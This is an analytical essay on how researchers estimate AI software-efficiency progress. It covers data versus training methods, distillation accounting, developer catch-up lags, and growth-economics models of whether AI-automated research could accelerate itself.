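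Forethought uses the first version's numbers to estimate the gain without larger training runs. With training compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the total gain falls from 21,400-fold to 155-fold, about half as much in log points. Nearly all of the remaining gain comes from a single invention, the Transformer.

Reinforcement learning, which produced many of the gains since 2024, is harder to assess. A model can learn this way only if it sometimes succeeds, and small models may fail too often for the method to work. This suggests that the improvement depends on scale, but researchers have not yet measured how the compute saving changes with the size of the training run.

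### How much better data contributed

Larger runs do not explain the most recent progress well. Ho notes that capabilities kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little. In a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. Ho thinks better data is the more likely explanation for recent gains.

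Gundlach and colleagues could not have detected gains from better data in their experiments, because they trained every model on the same web text and measured loss on that text. Loss on ordinary web text is also a poor measure of data quality, since a developer who adds mathematics problems wants the model to improve at mathematics, not at predicting web pages.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data has mattered far more than training methods. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and closer to the tasks people test. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 saw large amounts of mathematics, code and question-answering text written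 by other models. AI companies also pay experts to write problems and model answers. Scale AI and Surge AI, two firms that supply this work, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

Millidge offers this as a judgment from experience and proposes testing it by training old and new architectures on old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change matters more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a small version of this experiment. They took one published training method and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with combinations of them, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because loss is not comparable between datasets, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

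The 2025 dataset cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the 2025 training method cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about 65% of the sum of the two gains. But when Patel and Han changed both together, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, far less than the 44-fold gain from multiplying 12.0 by 3.7. Because the separate gains overstate the combined effect here too, the split between data and methods is only approximate.

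The contribution of each source may also be different for large models. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity and benefits a lot from careful filtering, whereas a large one can absorb almost everything useful. Forethought cites research that finds that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. If so, the benefit of filtering shrinks with scale, while the benefit of the Transformer grows. Patel and Han add that many of the changes in training methods were meant to keep very large runs stable, a benefit that experiments on small models don't measure.

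The distinction between data and scale matters for a forecast with fixed compute because a developer could keep improving its data without training a larger model. However, filtering the same web pages can improve the data only so much. Patel and Han drew most of their datasets from one public web crawl and did not test the main alternatives, which are data written by AI models or paid experts. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow AI-driven progress but not stop it.

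### The compute hidden in distillation and synthetic data

Some of the saving from better data comes from how researchers count compute. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one, and researchers usually count only the compute used to train the small model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, so it looks about 33 times more efficient.

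Suppose training the teacher took 100 units of compute and training the student took 3. Together they took 103 units, so the first student saved nothing. If the developer trains ten students from the same teacher, the total is 130 units, or 13 per student, which is about 8 times less than the teacher's 100 rather than 33 times less. The same problem arises with synthetic data, which is training text written by a model, because the student's training compute excludes the compute used to train and run that model.

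Reinforcement learning makes these sources even harder to separate. *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Patel, 2026) describes it as a way to turn compute into data: the model attempts a problem many times, an automatic checker picks out the correct attempts, and training makes those more likely. An analyst could credit the resulting gain to a new algorithm, to better data or to the compute used for the attempts.

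Distillation most affects estimates based on the model that reaches a fixed capability with the least compute, since that model may itself have been distilled from another. It may also affect the evidence from prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts that the cost of running models at a given capability fell about threefold a year, but attributes most of the fall to distillation.

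But distillation can't be the whole explanation. In their main estimate, Ho and colleagues leave out models known to be distilled and still find growth of 6 times a year. Companies don't always disclose distillation, so the exclusion is imperfect, and Ho thinks even some leading models may have learned partly from larger ones.

### Davidson's correction for growing training runs

Many forecasters use past growth in A to estimate the returns to research and then ask whether AI systems that do the research could keep progress accelerating with a fixed stock of chips. If larger training runs produced part of the past growth, this method overestimates those returns. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) agrees but argues that the error is probably small in the figures that AI companies calculate for themselves.

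Davidson uses invented numbers to show why the scale at which improvement is measured matters. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and better methods in 2026. It measures the improvement by using the scaling curve for its 2025 methods to estimate how much compute they would have needed to match the new model. To forecast progress with fixed compute, it should instead measure how well the 2026 methods perform at the 2025 scale.

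| | 2026 methods at the 2026 scale | 2026 methods at the 2025 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Compute the 2025 methods would need to match it | 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Efficiency gain | About 3 times | 2.5 times |

The correction is modest because compute only tripled between the two measurements. In another of Davidson's examples, a company discovers a method when its runs use 10²² FLOP and measures the gain after scaling up to 10²⁵. The method then appears to reduce the compute needed by a factor of 4, but without the larger runs the factor would have been only 1.1. Davidson suspects that companies measure progress every few months, which leaves little time for scaling to inflate the measured gain. Each new measurement also starts from recent methods, so the company doesn't count the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM again every year.

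The effect is not negligible even in Davidson's example, where the gain before rounding falls from 3.3 to 2.5 times. That is 24% less in log points, and an estimate of the returns to research based on it would fall by the same proportion. The example also implies a milder scale dependence than Gundlach and colleagues measured for the Transformer. If the year's new methods had gained from scale as strongly as the Transformer did over the LSTM, the corrected gain would be about 2.2 times, or 35% less in log points. That would be an extreme year, since the Transformer was an unusually large change.

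By contrast, Ho considers self-sustaining acceleration less likely than before, though still possible, after reviewing the evidence on scale dependence. This is because existing models leave out the contribution of larger training runs and so probably overstate the effect of research. Part of the disagreement is about which growth rate to start from. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate could need a large correction because it covers 11 years in which compute grew enormously, while a company's own yearly figure needs a much smaller one.

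Davidson's correction also leaves out the effect of scale on discovery. It measures what the 2026 methods would achieve with 2025 compute, but the company might not have found those methods without its larger runs. Multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique, attracted little interest in 2019 because researchers tested it on models too small to run short of memory. As Josephson points out, it became valuable once models grew. Developers with frozen compute might miss the next such method. Forethought notes that past scaling could also help them, because today's much larger runs may have opened up methods that researchers have barely begun to explore.

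A company could settle much of this by using its current methods to train a model at last year's scale and publishing the result beside last year's scaling curve. In Davidson's example, the extra run would cost a third as much as the new model. If the gain at the old scale was nearly as large as at the new one, Davidson's small correction would be right for that company. If most of the gain disappeared at the old scale, Ho's concern would apply even to yearly figures. Runs at several smaller sizes would show whether the curves diverge steadily, and repeating them with last year's data would separate the contribution of data from that of new methods. The company would also need to test the finished models on real tasks, because loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning.

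## Whether developers share one level of software efficiency

A test like that would measure one company's software efficiency. Most published estimates, and many economic models, instead give the whole industry a single value of A that depends only on the date. This lets a researcher put every developer's models into one equation and estimate the growth of A from their release dates. Estimating a separate A for each developer would require several models per developer with known training compute, and outsiders rarely have that data.

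Some pairs of models are hard to reconcile with the assumption that developers share one level of software efficiency. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 and Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters. They score 147 and 146 on the ECI, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 100 times as much training compute (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with 4.8 × 10²⁴ for Qwen3). The Grok 4 estimate is speculative, and the Qwen3 estimate excludes the compute other models used to generate any of its training text. Even so, the errors would have to be enormous for the two companies to have had equally efficient software.

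### Whitfill's objection

The assumption would do little harm if the differences between developers averaged out, but Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains why they may not. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated how much the loss falls when developers use more training text, and how much it falls with each passing year. The growth of software efficiency is the second effect divided by the first:

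growth of A = β_year / β

Here β is the exponent for the amount of text, and β_year is the yearly effect. (Whitfill leaves out the number of parameters for simplicity, but the same argument applies to it.)

If the developers with the best software in any given year train on less text than the others, their models do better than the amount of text would predict, and the fitted equation underestimates the benefit of extra text. The estimate of β is then too small, and dividing by it overstates the rate of progress. If the best developers use more text than the others, β is too large and progress is understated. Whitfill sees reasons for either pattern. A company with strong data engineering probably has both good algorithms and a lot of data, but a company that already leads with a modest dataset has little reason to enlarge it.

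To see how large the error could be, Whitfill took the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and added invented differences in quality between developers. The true rate of progress in the simulation was 45% a year. The equation gave 16.5% when the correlation between quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns that the exact numbers depend on how much the developers differ.

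The claim that progress could be nine times slower than published comes from a different comparison. β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the software fixed, but about 0.04 in the 2024 study. If the experimental value is right and the yearly effect stays the same, the published growth rate is about nine times too high. Dividing by nine in log points would reduce threefold yearly growth (1.10 log points) to 13% a year (0.12 log points), and the compute needed for a given capability would take more than five years to halve.

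Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 study attributes its low value to the scale of the models in its data. The full correction also seems too large. At 13% a year, software would have improved only 1.8-fold in the five years between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, far less than the comparison of those two models suggests. But a smaller correction could still matter, because in the simulation a moderate correlation doubled the measured rate.

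Whitfill's remedy is to run experiments or find an outside event that changed how much compute developers had without changing their software. Export controls on chips probably don't qualify, because developers who are short of chips have more reason to work on efficiency.

### A better developer that enters late

When developers differ in software efficiency, the timing of their releases can also distort a trend. In a hypothetical example, two developers each double their software efficiency every year. Developer Y is always three times as efficient as Developer X but releases nothing until 2025.

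| | Compute needed in 2024 | Compute needed in 2025 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer X | 120 | 60 | 2 times |
| Developer Y | 40 (no release) | 20 | 2 times |
| Cheapest released model | 120 | 20 | 6 times |

A researcher who tracks the released model that needs the least compute will report sixfold progress in a year, even though no developer's software efficiency more than doubled. The other factor of 3 is Y's head start, which existed in 2024 but was not in the data. The error shrinks over a longer sample. If both developers continue at the same pace until 2028, the compute required falls 48-fold in four years, or 2.6-fold a year. But if better developers keep arriving, the measured rate stays too high.

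### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

The sixfold figure still correctly measures how much less compute it took to reproduce the capability with released methods. This is an example of catch-up progress, which reduces the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress raises the best capability that anyone can reach with a given amount of compute. If all developers share one A and the scaling curves are parallel, the two rates are equal. In practice, catch-up is probably faster, because followers can copy methods that others have shown to work and can train on the outputs of stronger models.

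Aaron Scher of MIRI estimated catch-up progress at 16 to 60 times a year. Like Ho and colleagues in their check at fixed capability, Scher fitted a line to the models that used the least training compute at each of several capability levels. The median slope is 16 times a year. The higher figure is a weighted average, which is more sensitive to steep slopes than a median is, and Epoch AI reports that one capability level gave a slope of 30,000 times a year. After considering other evidence, Scher's best guess is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The method is open to the late-entry error.

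The rate of catch-up progress is the right one for predicting when a capability will spread. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can help a novice make a biological weapon. If efficiency improves 16-fold a year, others could train an equally capable model with 4 × 10²³ FLOP two years later. If it improves 3-fold a year, they would still need about 10²⁵ FLOP. Predicting what the leading company's next model will do requires the frontier rate, and using Scher's figure for that would probably greatly overstate progress.

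### Whether a rival with less compute can challenge the leader

Industrial economists would ask whether rivals catch up fast enough to make the market contestable, so that a leader has to fear a rival with far less compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho points out that better software closes such a gap only if it helps the company with less compute more, since equal gains would leave the ratio between them unchanged.

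The lags are short given such a large difference in compute. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from 4 to 14 months. For open-weight models, many of them Chinese, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months behind closed models in early 2026, or six months if catching up requires the open model to score higher than the closed one.

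Some of this closeness may come from tuning to public tests. The US government's testing center, CAISI (2026), estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind on the center's own benchmarks, some of them unpublished, but only about two months behind on those DeepSeek had chosen. The lag also depends on the task. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in a front-end coding test (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026), but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind in cyberattacks.

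These figures measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability. A challenger cares more about how long it will take to reach the leader's present capability. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimates that Kimi K3 was about five months behind by the first measure, but that Chinese developers would need roughly 9 to 11 months to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, because the American trend is steeper.

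It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model but only about 5 to 6 months to match the first strong agents. But by late November, Tom's Hardware was reporting in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to nine months.

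How much of the closeness is due to software depends on the compute gap. If two developers have equal software and their effective compute grows at the same rate g, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

lag = ln(compute ratio) / g

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. If g is 2.6 log points a year, the growth rate that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker inferred from time horizons, this gap in compute would put Chinese companies 12.8 months behind. IFP itself estimates a lag of 13 months and thinks distillation recovers about 6.5 of them. Halving the lag is equivalent to taking the square root of the compute ratio, so Chinese companies would perform as if they had a quarter of the American compute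 instead of a sixteenth.

But the AI Futures Project uses a national ratio of 5, and notes that both countries divide their chips among many companies. A ratio of 5 between developers would give a lag of 7.4 months even without distillation, which is about what Epoch AI observes. The disagreement about software is therefore partly about how many chips each developer has.

### How a follower could make up the difference

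Ho expects richer companies to innovate faster because they can run more experiments, pay researchers more and benefit most from improvements that grow with scale. OpenAI and Google, for example, developed modern Transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. A poorer company could still innovate faster than the leader, since having fewer resources gives it a reason to try risky ideas that save compute. DeepSeek has produced well-known examples of such ideas. But when a follower publishes an innovation, the leader can use it too.

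Copying is easier than inventing, even when the leader keeps its methods secret. Academics built RoseTTAFold, a system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of the release of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, though they knew only the outline of its design. RoseTTAFold's average score was about 80%, fairly close to AlphaFold 2's 90%. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But a follower still has to train a new model, which might take three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so Epoch AI concludes that copying has not spared them the cost of research.

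The follower's clearest advantage is that it can train on the leader's outputs, while the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Anthropic had traced over 16 million interactions, from more than 24,000 accounts, to three Chinese companies that Anthropic believed were collecting training data. Ho estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to pass much of its R1 model's reasoning ability to smaller models. Ho guesses that the practice shrinks a compute gap by a factor of several, but not enough to close a tenfold gap.

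ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned the company's AI division from distilling outside models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Zhang thinks imitating Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would make it hard to get ahead.

Leading developers can also restrict this access. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. ChinaTalk doubts that this will be enough for coding, where customers still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes.

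Chips are the other weak point. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to an expert who spoke to the Council on Foreign Relations. The US government has since tightened its rules on renting such chips to Chinese companies, and Zhipu AI has reportedly delayed releases for lack of them. Anthropic argues that closing both routes, which would benefit it commercially, could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months.

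On this evidence, better software alone probably doesn't let a rival with a tenth of the compute take the lead in general capability. But it can let the rival compete for customers who are satisfied with what the leader offered six months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than the closest American model on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs, which limits what leaders can charge for older capabilities.

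### What a model of competition needs

An economic model with one A for the industry can't represent any of this, because every developer gets each improvement at once. It needs a software level for each developer and a rate at which knowledge spreads between them. A simple version for the follower is

growth of A_follower = h + s × ln(A_leader / A_follower)

where h is the growth from the follower's own research and s is the speed at which it absorbs the leader's methods. Suppose the leader's software triples every year (1.10 log points) and the follower's own research would double its software (0.69). If s is 1 per year, the leader's advantage settles at a factor of 1.5. If s is 0.25, it settles at about 5.

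The copying term falls to zero as the follower's software efficiency approaches the leader's, so the follower can overtake in software only if its own research is faster. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need ten times the leader's software efficiency to match the leader overall, but copying the leader's methods can at best make their software equally efficient. The model needs a separate term for distillation, because distillation depends on access to the leader's models and stops helping once the follower's models are as capable.

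The difference matters most when forecasting what happens if the leader slows down. If followers progressed independently, they would continue at their old pace and eventually pass the leader. In the equation above, if the leader's growth falls from 1.10 to 0.80 log points a year, the follower's growth eventually falls to 0.80 too, because there is less left to copy. ChinaTalk similarly estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the split between h and s, which can't be inferred from the observed lag because fast copying, strong domestic research and a smaller compute gap would all shorten the lag.

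## How growth economics models the search for better software

The equation for a follower's software takes h, the growth from the follower's own research, as given. Growth economics instead models better software as something researchers produce, so growth depends on how much research they do.

### Jones's equation

An exogenous trend is one that nothing else in the model affects. If software efficiency, A, follows an exogenous trend of threefold growth a year, it triples whether a thousand people work on it or nobody does. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an alternative for the productivity of a whole economy, and economists have since applied it to single technologies. For software it reads

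dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which A rises. R is research input, the combined effort put into finding better software, and δ (delta) is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the research input doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling it makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, because people who work at the same time repeat one another's experiments. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its role is clearer after dividing both sides by A:

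growth of A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

With a team of constant size, A grows at a constant rate if β is 0, but its growth rate halves each time A doubles if β is 1.

Suppose that A has tripled every year while research input grew 2.4-fold a year (0.86 log points), and that hiring then stops, so research input stays constant. If the trend is exogenous, A still rises 243-fold over the next five years. In Jones's equation with λ at 1, A rises 2.2-fold in the first year but only 1.25-fold in the fifth, for a total of 8.4-fold over the five years. With λ at 0.5, the five-year gain is 19-fold, because the same past growth then implies a slower rise in the difficulty of finding ideas.

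### Returns to research

On a steady path, A and R each grow at a constant rate. The growth of A can stay constant only if the rise in R^λ exactly offsets the fall in A^(−β), which in log points means

λ × growth of R = β × growth of A

Rearranging gives the returns to research, r:

r = λ/β = growth of A ÷ growth of R

In the example, r is 1.10/0.86, or 1.28. Each time cumulative research input doubles, A doubles 1.28 times, a 2.4-fold increase. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this division of growth rates the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates. It is attractive because it needs only the two growth rates, not separate values for λ and β.

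The best-known application of the equation is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Between 1948 and 2014, American productivity grew by 1.41% a year while research input grew by 5.15%, so the naive method gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues use a slightly different method and get about 0.32. At that value, the country had to double its research input to raise productivity by 25%. They also found that steady progress required ever more researchers in fields from agriculture to semiconductors.

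### Why the threshold is 1

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A, because better software lets the same chips run more of them. R is then a constant multiple of A. Substituting this into the growth equation leaves A with an exponent of λ − β:

growth of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, r is above 1 and growth speeds up as A rises, even with no extra people or chips. If r is below 1, growth slows, and if r is exactly 1, A grows at a constant rate.

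Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes 3 times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. Continued forever, this second series adds up to 8 months, at which point efficiency in the equation becomes infinite, though in reality it would reach some limit first.

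Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but r is 0.63 when the number of papers needed grows faster than the number of AI researchers and 1.71 when it grows more slowly. So Bloom's finding that ideas get harder to find does not by itself rule out acceleration. Eth and Davidson cite estimates of r between 5 and 7 for computing hardware, where research also became steadily more expensive, though they suspect these figures are somewhat too high.

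Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. If r is 0.7, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month, A still rises about 30-fold in ten months. The speed of an acceleration also depends on λ as well as r. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes three months, efficiency in the equation becomes infinite after 10 months when λ is 1, but after 19 months when λ is 0.5. Forecasters who agree on r can therefore disagree about the speed, and data from a period of steady growth can't resolve the disagreement because only the ratio of λ to β can be estimated from them.

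### Published estimates

The best data come from computer chess. Developers kept improving Stockfish, an open-source chess program, between 2013 and 2024, and the gains in its playing strength show how much less computation later versions needed to play as well as earlier ones. Erdil and colleagues used this record to estimate an r of 0.83, though chess programs have little in common with language models.

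For AI itself, Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured research input by the number of papers published each year in computer vision and in language processing. They had only an average growth rate of software efficiency for each field, not yearly figures, so they started from loose prior assumptions about λ and β and updated them on the data. Their ranges therefore partly reflect those assumptions.

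The other estimates involve more judgment. Eth and Davidson compare growth in efficiency with growth in research across several fields. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from an estimate for computer vision and adjust it for a future in which AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* divides its pooled rate for efficiency by the growth of laboratory staff.

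| Source | r | Range | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Computer vision, with papers as input |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Language models, with papers as input |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Computer vision, with adjustments |
| Eth and Davidson | None given | 1 to 4 | Several fields, with adjustments |
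| *Efficiency vs Capability* | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Mainly the cost of running models, with staff as input |

Four of the five central values are above 1, though all but one of the ranges include 1. The estimates are also not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Eth and Davidson rely on Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, as do Davidson and Houlden. Ho and Whitfill use a statistical method that Ho helped develop for the chess study.

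Eth and Davidson begin their case for acceleration with this figure of 1.4 and Epoch AI's estimates for other kinds of software: 1.6 for the amount of data game-playing systems need to learn, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. For algorithms in general, they divide a median improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives 4. They put little trust in this last estimate.

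Eth and Davidson then argue that efficiency figures miss part of the progress. Post-training improvements multiply the gains from better pretraining, and new capabilities make each AI researcher more useful. Either could raise r by up to a factor of 2, which gives their range of 1 to 4 for r. But the past gains came while computing power was growing quickly, and researchers may have needed that computing power to find and test ideas. With hardware fixed, they reduce their estimate to between 0.5 and 2. They conclude that acceleration is reasonably likely but far from certain.

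Davidson and Houlden put a number on each adjustment:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting value from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Double it, because more efficient training also gives more capable AI researchers | 2.8 |
| Raise it for post-training improvements | 4 |
| Lower it, because compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Lower it, because researchers no longer get larger machines to exploit | 1.7 |
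| Lower it, because returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Published data can support only parts of this chain. For example, the factor of 2 in the second row is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Using 1.7 would lower the final median r from 1.2 to about 1.0, which is the threshold, while using 2.5 would raise it to 1.5. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge the uncertainty by letting r be three times higher or lower than 1.2.

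### How the choice of inputs changes r

The naive method makes it easy to see where the disagreement comes from. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown by about 0.86 log points a year since late 2022, according to *Efficiency vs Capability*. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year, or 1.19 log points, in an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Dividing the growth of A by each of these gives two sets of values for r:

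| Growth of A per year | r with staff as the input | r with chips as the input |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 3 times | 1.28 | 0.92 |
| 6 times | 2.08 | 1.50 |
| 10 times | 2.68 | 1.93 |

All four growth rates fall within the range of published estimates, so uncertainty about past progress alone can put r anywhere from half the threshold to more than twice the threshold. The choice of input matters most near the middle of the range. If A triples each year, r is above 1 when staff are the input and below 1 when chips are. Davidson's 24% correction for larger training runs could also bring r below 1, by reducing it from 1.28 to 0.97.

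Research needs both people and chips, so a combined measure is more realistic than either alone. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending. They reason that a company that minimizes its costs spends on each input until another dollar would bring the same benefit from any of them, so an input's share of spending equals the elasticity of research effort to that input. They take staff, experimental compute and A all to be growing about threefold a year, which makes r exactly 1 whatever the shares are.

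Ho and Whitfill do a similar calculation for OpenAI. They estimate that compute makes up about two thirds of its research spending and grows by 1.3 log points a year, while staff grow by 0.85, which gives a weighted average of 1.15. If A grows by 1.1, r is about 0.96, roughly half the 1.89 they get for language models when they count papers.

Neither measure covers all the research that contributed to the progress. A count of papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which today's language models use and which drew heavily on computer vision research. A count of OpenAI's staff and chips leaves out academic research. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would lower the growth of R and raise r. But many academic ideas may never work at the scale of leading models, and omitting those ideas matters little.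 Erdil and colleagues describe the same difficulty in chess, where the input could be the few people who work on the best programs or everyone who studies game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow group usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing.

A combined measure also changes the threshold that r must exceed for progress to accelerate. The threshold is 1 when AI supplies all the research input. If much of that input is experimental compute and the stock of chips is fixed, AI researchers increase only part of R, so the threshold is higher than 1.

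Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments each year. But past research already had this benefit. If research input is the number of experiments of a given size, then it grew with both the chips and their software efficiency, so R grew faster than A and r was below 1. Growth that stayed steady only because of new chips would slow without them. Davidson and Houlden's better answer is that the most informative experiments are nearly as large as the leading models' training runs. Those runs kept growing, so extra compute never let companies do many more such experiments, and it may have contributed less to past progress than its growth suggests.

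### Whether the past was a steady path

Dividing growth rates gives r exactly only if the growth of A is constant. When it is changing, Jones's equation implies

yearly change in the log of A's growth rate = λ × growth of R − β × growth of A

If progress is speeding up, the left side is positive and the naive method underestimates r. Suppose that A grows by 1.10 log points a year, the log of that rate rises by 0.10 a year, and R grows by 0.86 log points a year. The naive method gives an r of 1.28, but the true value is 1.45 if λ is 1 and 1.66 if λ is 0.5. This is why Erdil and colleagues warn that the naive method can mislead when λ is small.

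Frontier capability has probably been rising faster since 2024, which would make the naive figure too low, but research input may also have accelerated, which would make it too high. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this implies that R has grown much faster than staff numbers indicate.

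The two growth figures also cover different periods. The figure of threefold growth in A is for 2012 to 2023, while the figure of 0.86 for staff is for the hiring boom after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Even if both are right, software would need time to respond to the faster hiring. In Jones's equation, a small gap between the actual growth rate of A and its steady rate halves in about 10 months if λ is 1, but in 2.7 years if λ is 0.3. A ratio of growth rates from the early years of the boom could therefore be far from its steady value.

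### Whether research input drove the progress

All estimates of r assume that more research caused more progress. The data can barely test this assumption when research and progress both grow smoothly. Erdil and colleagues found a correlation of 0.974 between the logarithms of productivity and research input in Bloom's American data. With a correlation that high, 67 years of observations are worth about 3 independent ones for estimating λ and β separately.

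When they fitted the full equation, they could not reject λ = 0, which would mean that research input had no effect on productivity. They conclude that belief in such an effect has to rest on other grounds, not that research is useless. It would be strange if nobody's work affected the efficiency of AI software. But the record for language models is much shorter than Bloom's, and an exogenous trend would fit it about as well as Jones's equation does. The case for the equation therefore rests mostly on the plausible idea that software improves because people work on it.

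### Whether the relation would survive automation

Even a perfect estimate of r from the past would be based on human researchers whose numbers grew by a factor of two or three a year, while automation could increase research input by orders of magnitude in a short time. Jones's equation sets no limit on how much work can be done in parallel, so with λ at 1, a millionfold increase in research input would compress a year of progress into half a minute. Ho and Whitfill object that some experiments take time to run and some discoveries depend on earlier ones, no matter how many researchers there are. They cite an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current level of software limits how much extra research input can achieve. This avoids the absurd result but makes the equation harder to estimate.

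The equation also leaves out the time needed to train a new model, which can be months. Eth and Davidson think this would delay an acceleration but not prevent it, because a developer could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If efficiency rose 30-fold, the developer could cut a two-month run to about 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model.

A constant r is another simplification. Software can't improve without limit on a fixed stock of chips, so r must eventually fall to 0. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by the same amount with each doubling of software, though they admit this assumption could be too strong or too weak. How long an acceleration could last depends on where the limit lies, and there is currently little evidence about that.

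The threshold of 1 also depends on the effective number of AI researchers rising in proportion to A, which measures training efficiency. The number could rise more slowly or more quickly than that. If it rises as A^c, progress accelerates when r is greater than 1/c. If the only benefit is that models need less compute to run, and this falls as the square root of training compute, c is 0.5 and r would have to exceed 2. Davidson and Houlden also count the greater capability of the models that efficient training makes possible, and their factor of 2 in the table above is an estimate of c. With that estimate, r as measured from training efficiency would only have to exceed 0.5, before any allowance for fixed compute. An r of 1.28 is well below 2 and far above 0.5.

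## Whether research labour can replace experimental compute

Fixed compute raises the threshold for acceleration because research needs compute as well as researchers. Testing a new training method usually requires training models with and without it, which uses chips. If a company's stock of chips stops growing, AI can still give it many more researchers, but they have to share the same chips. Their value then depends on whether they can make up for the experiments they can't run, for example by planning tests better or working out some answers without running any.

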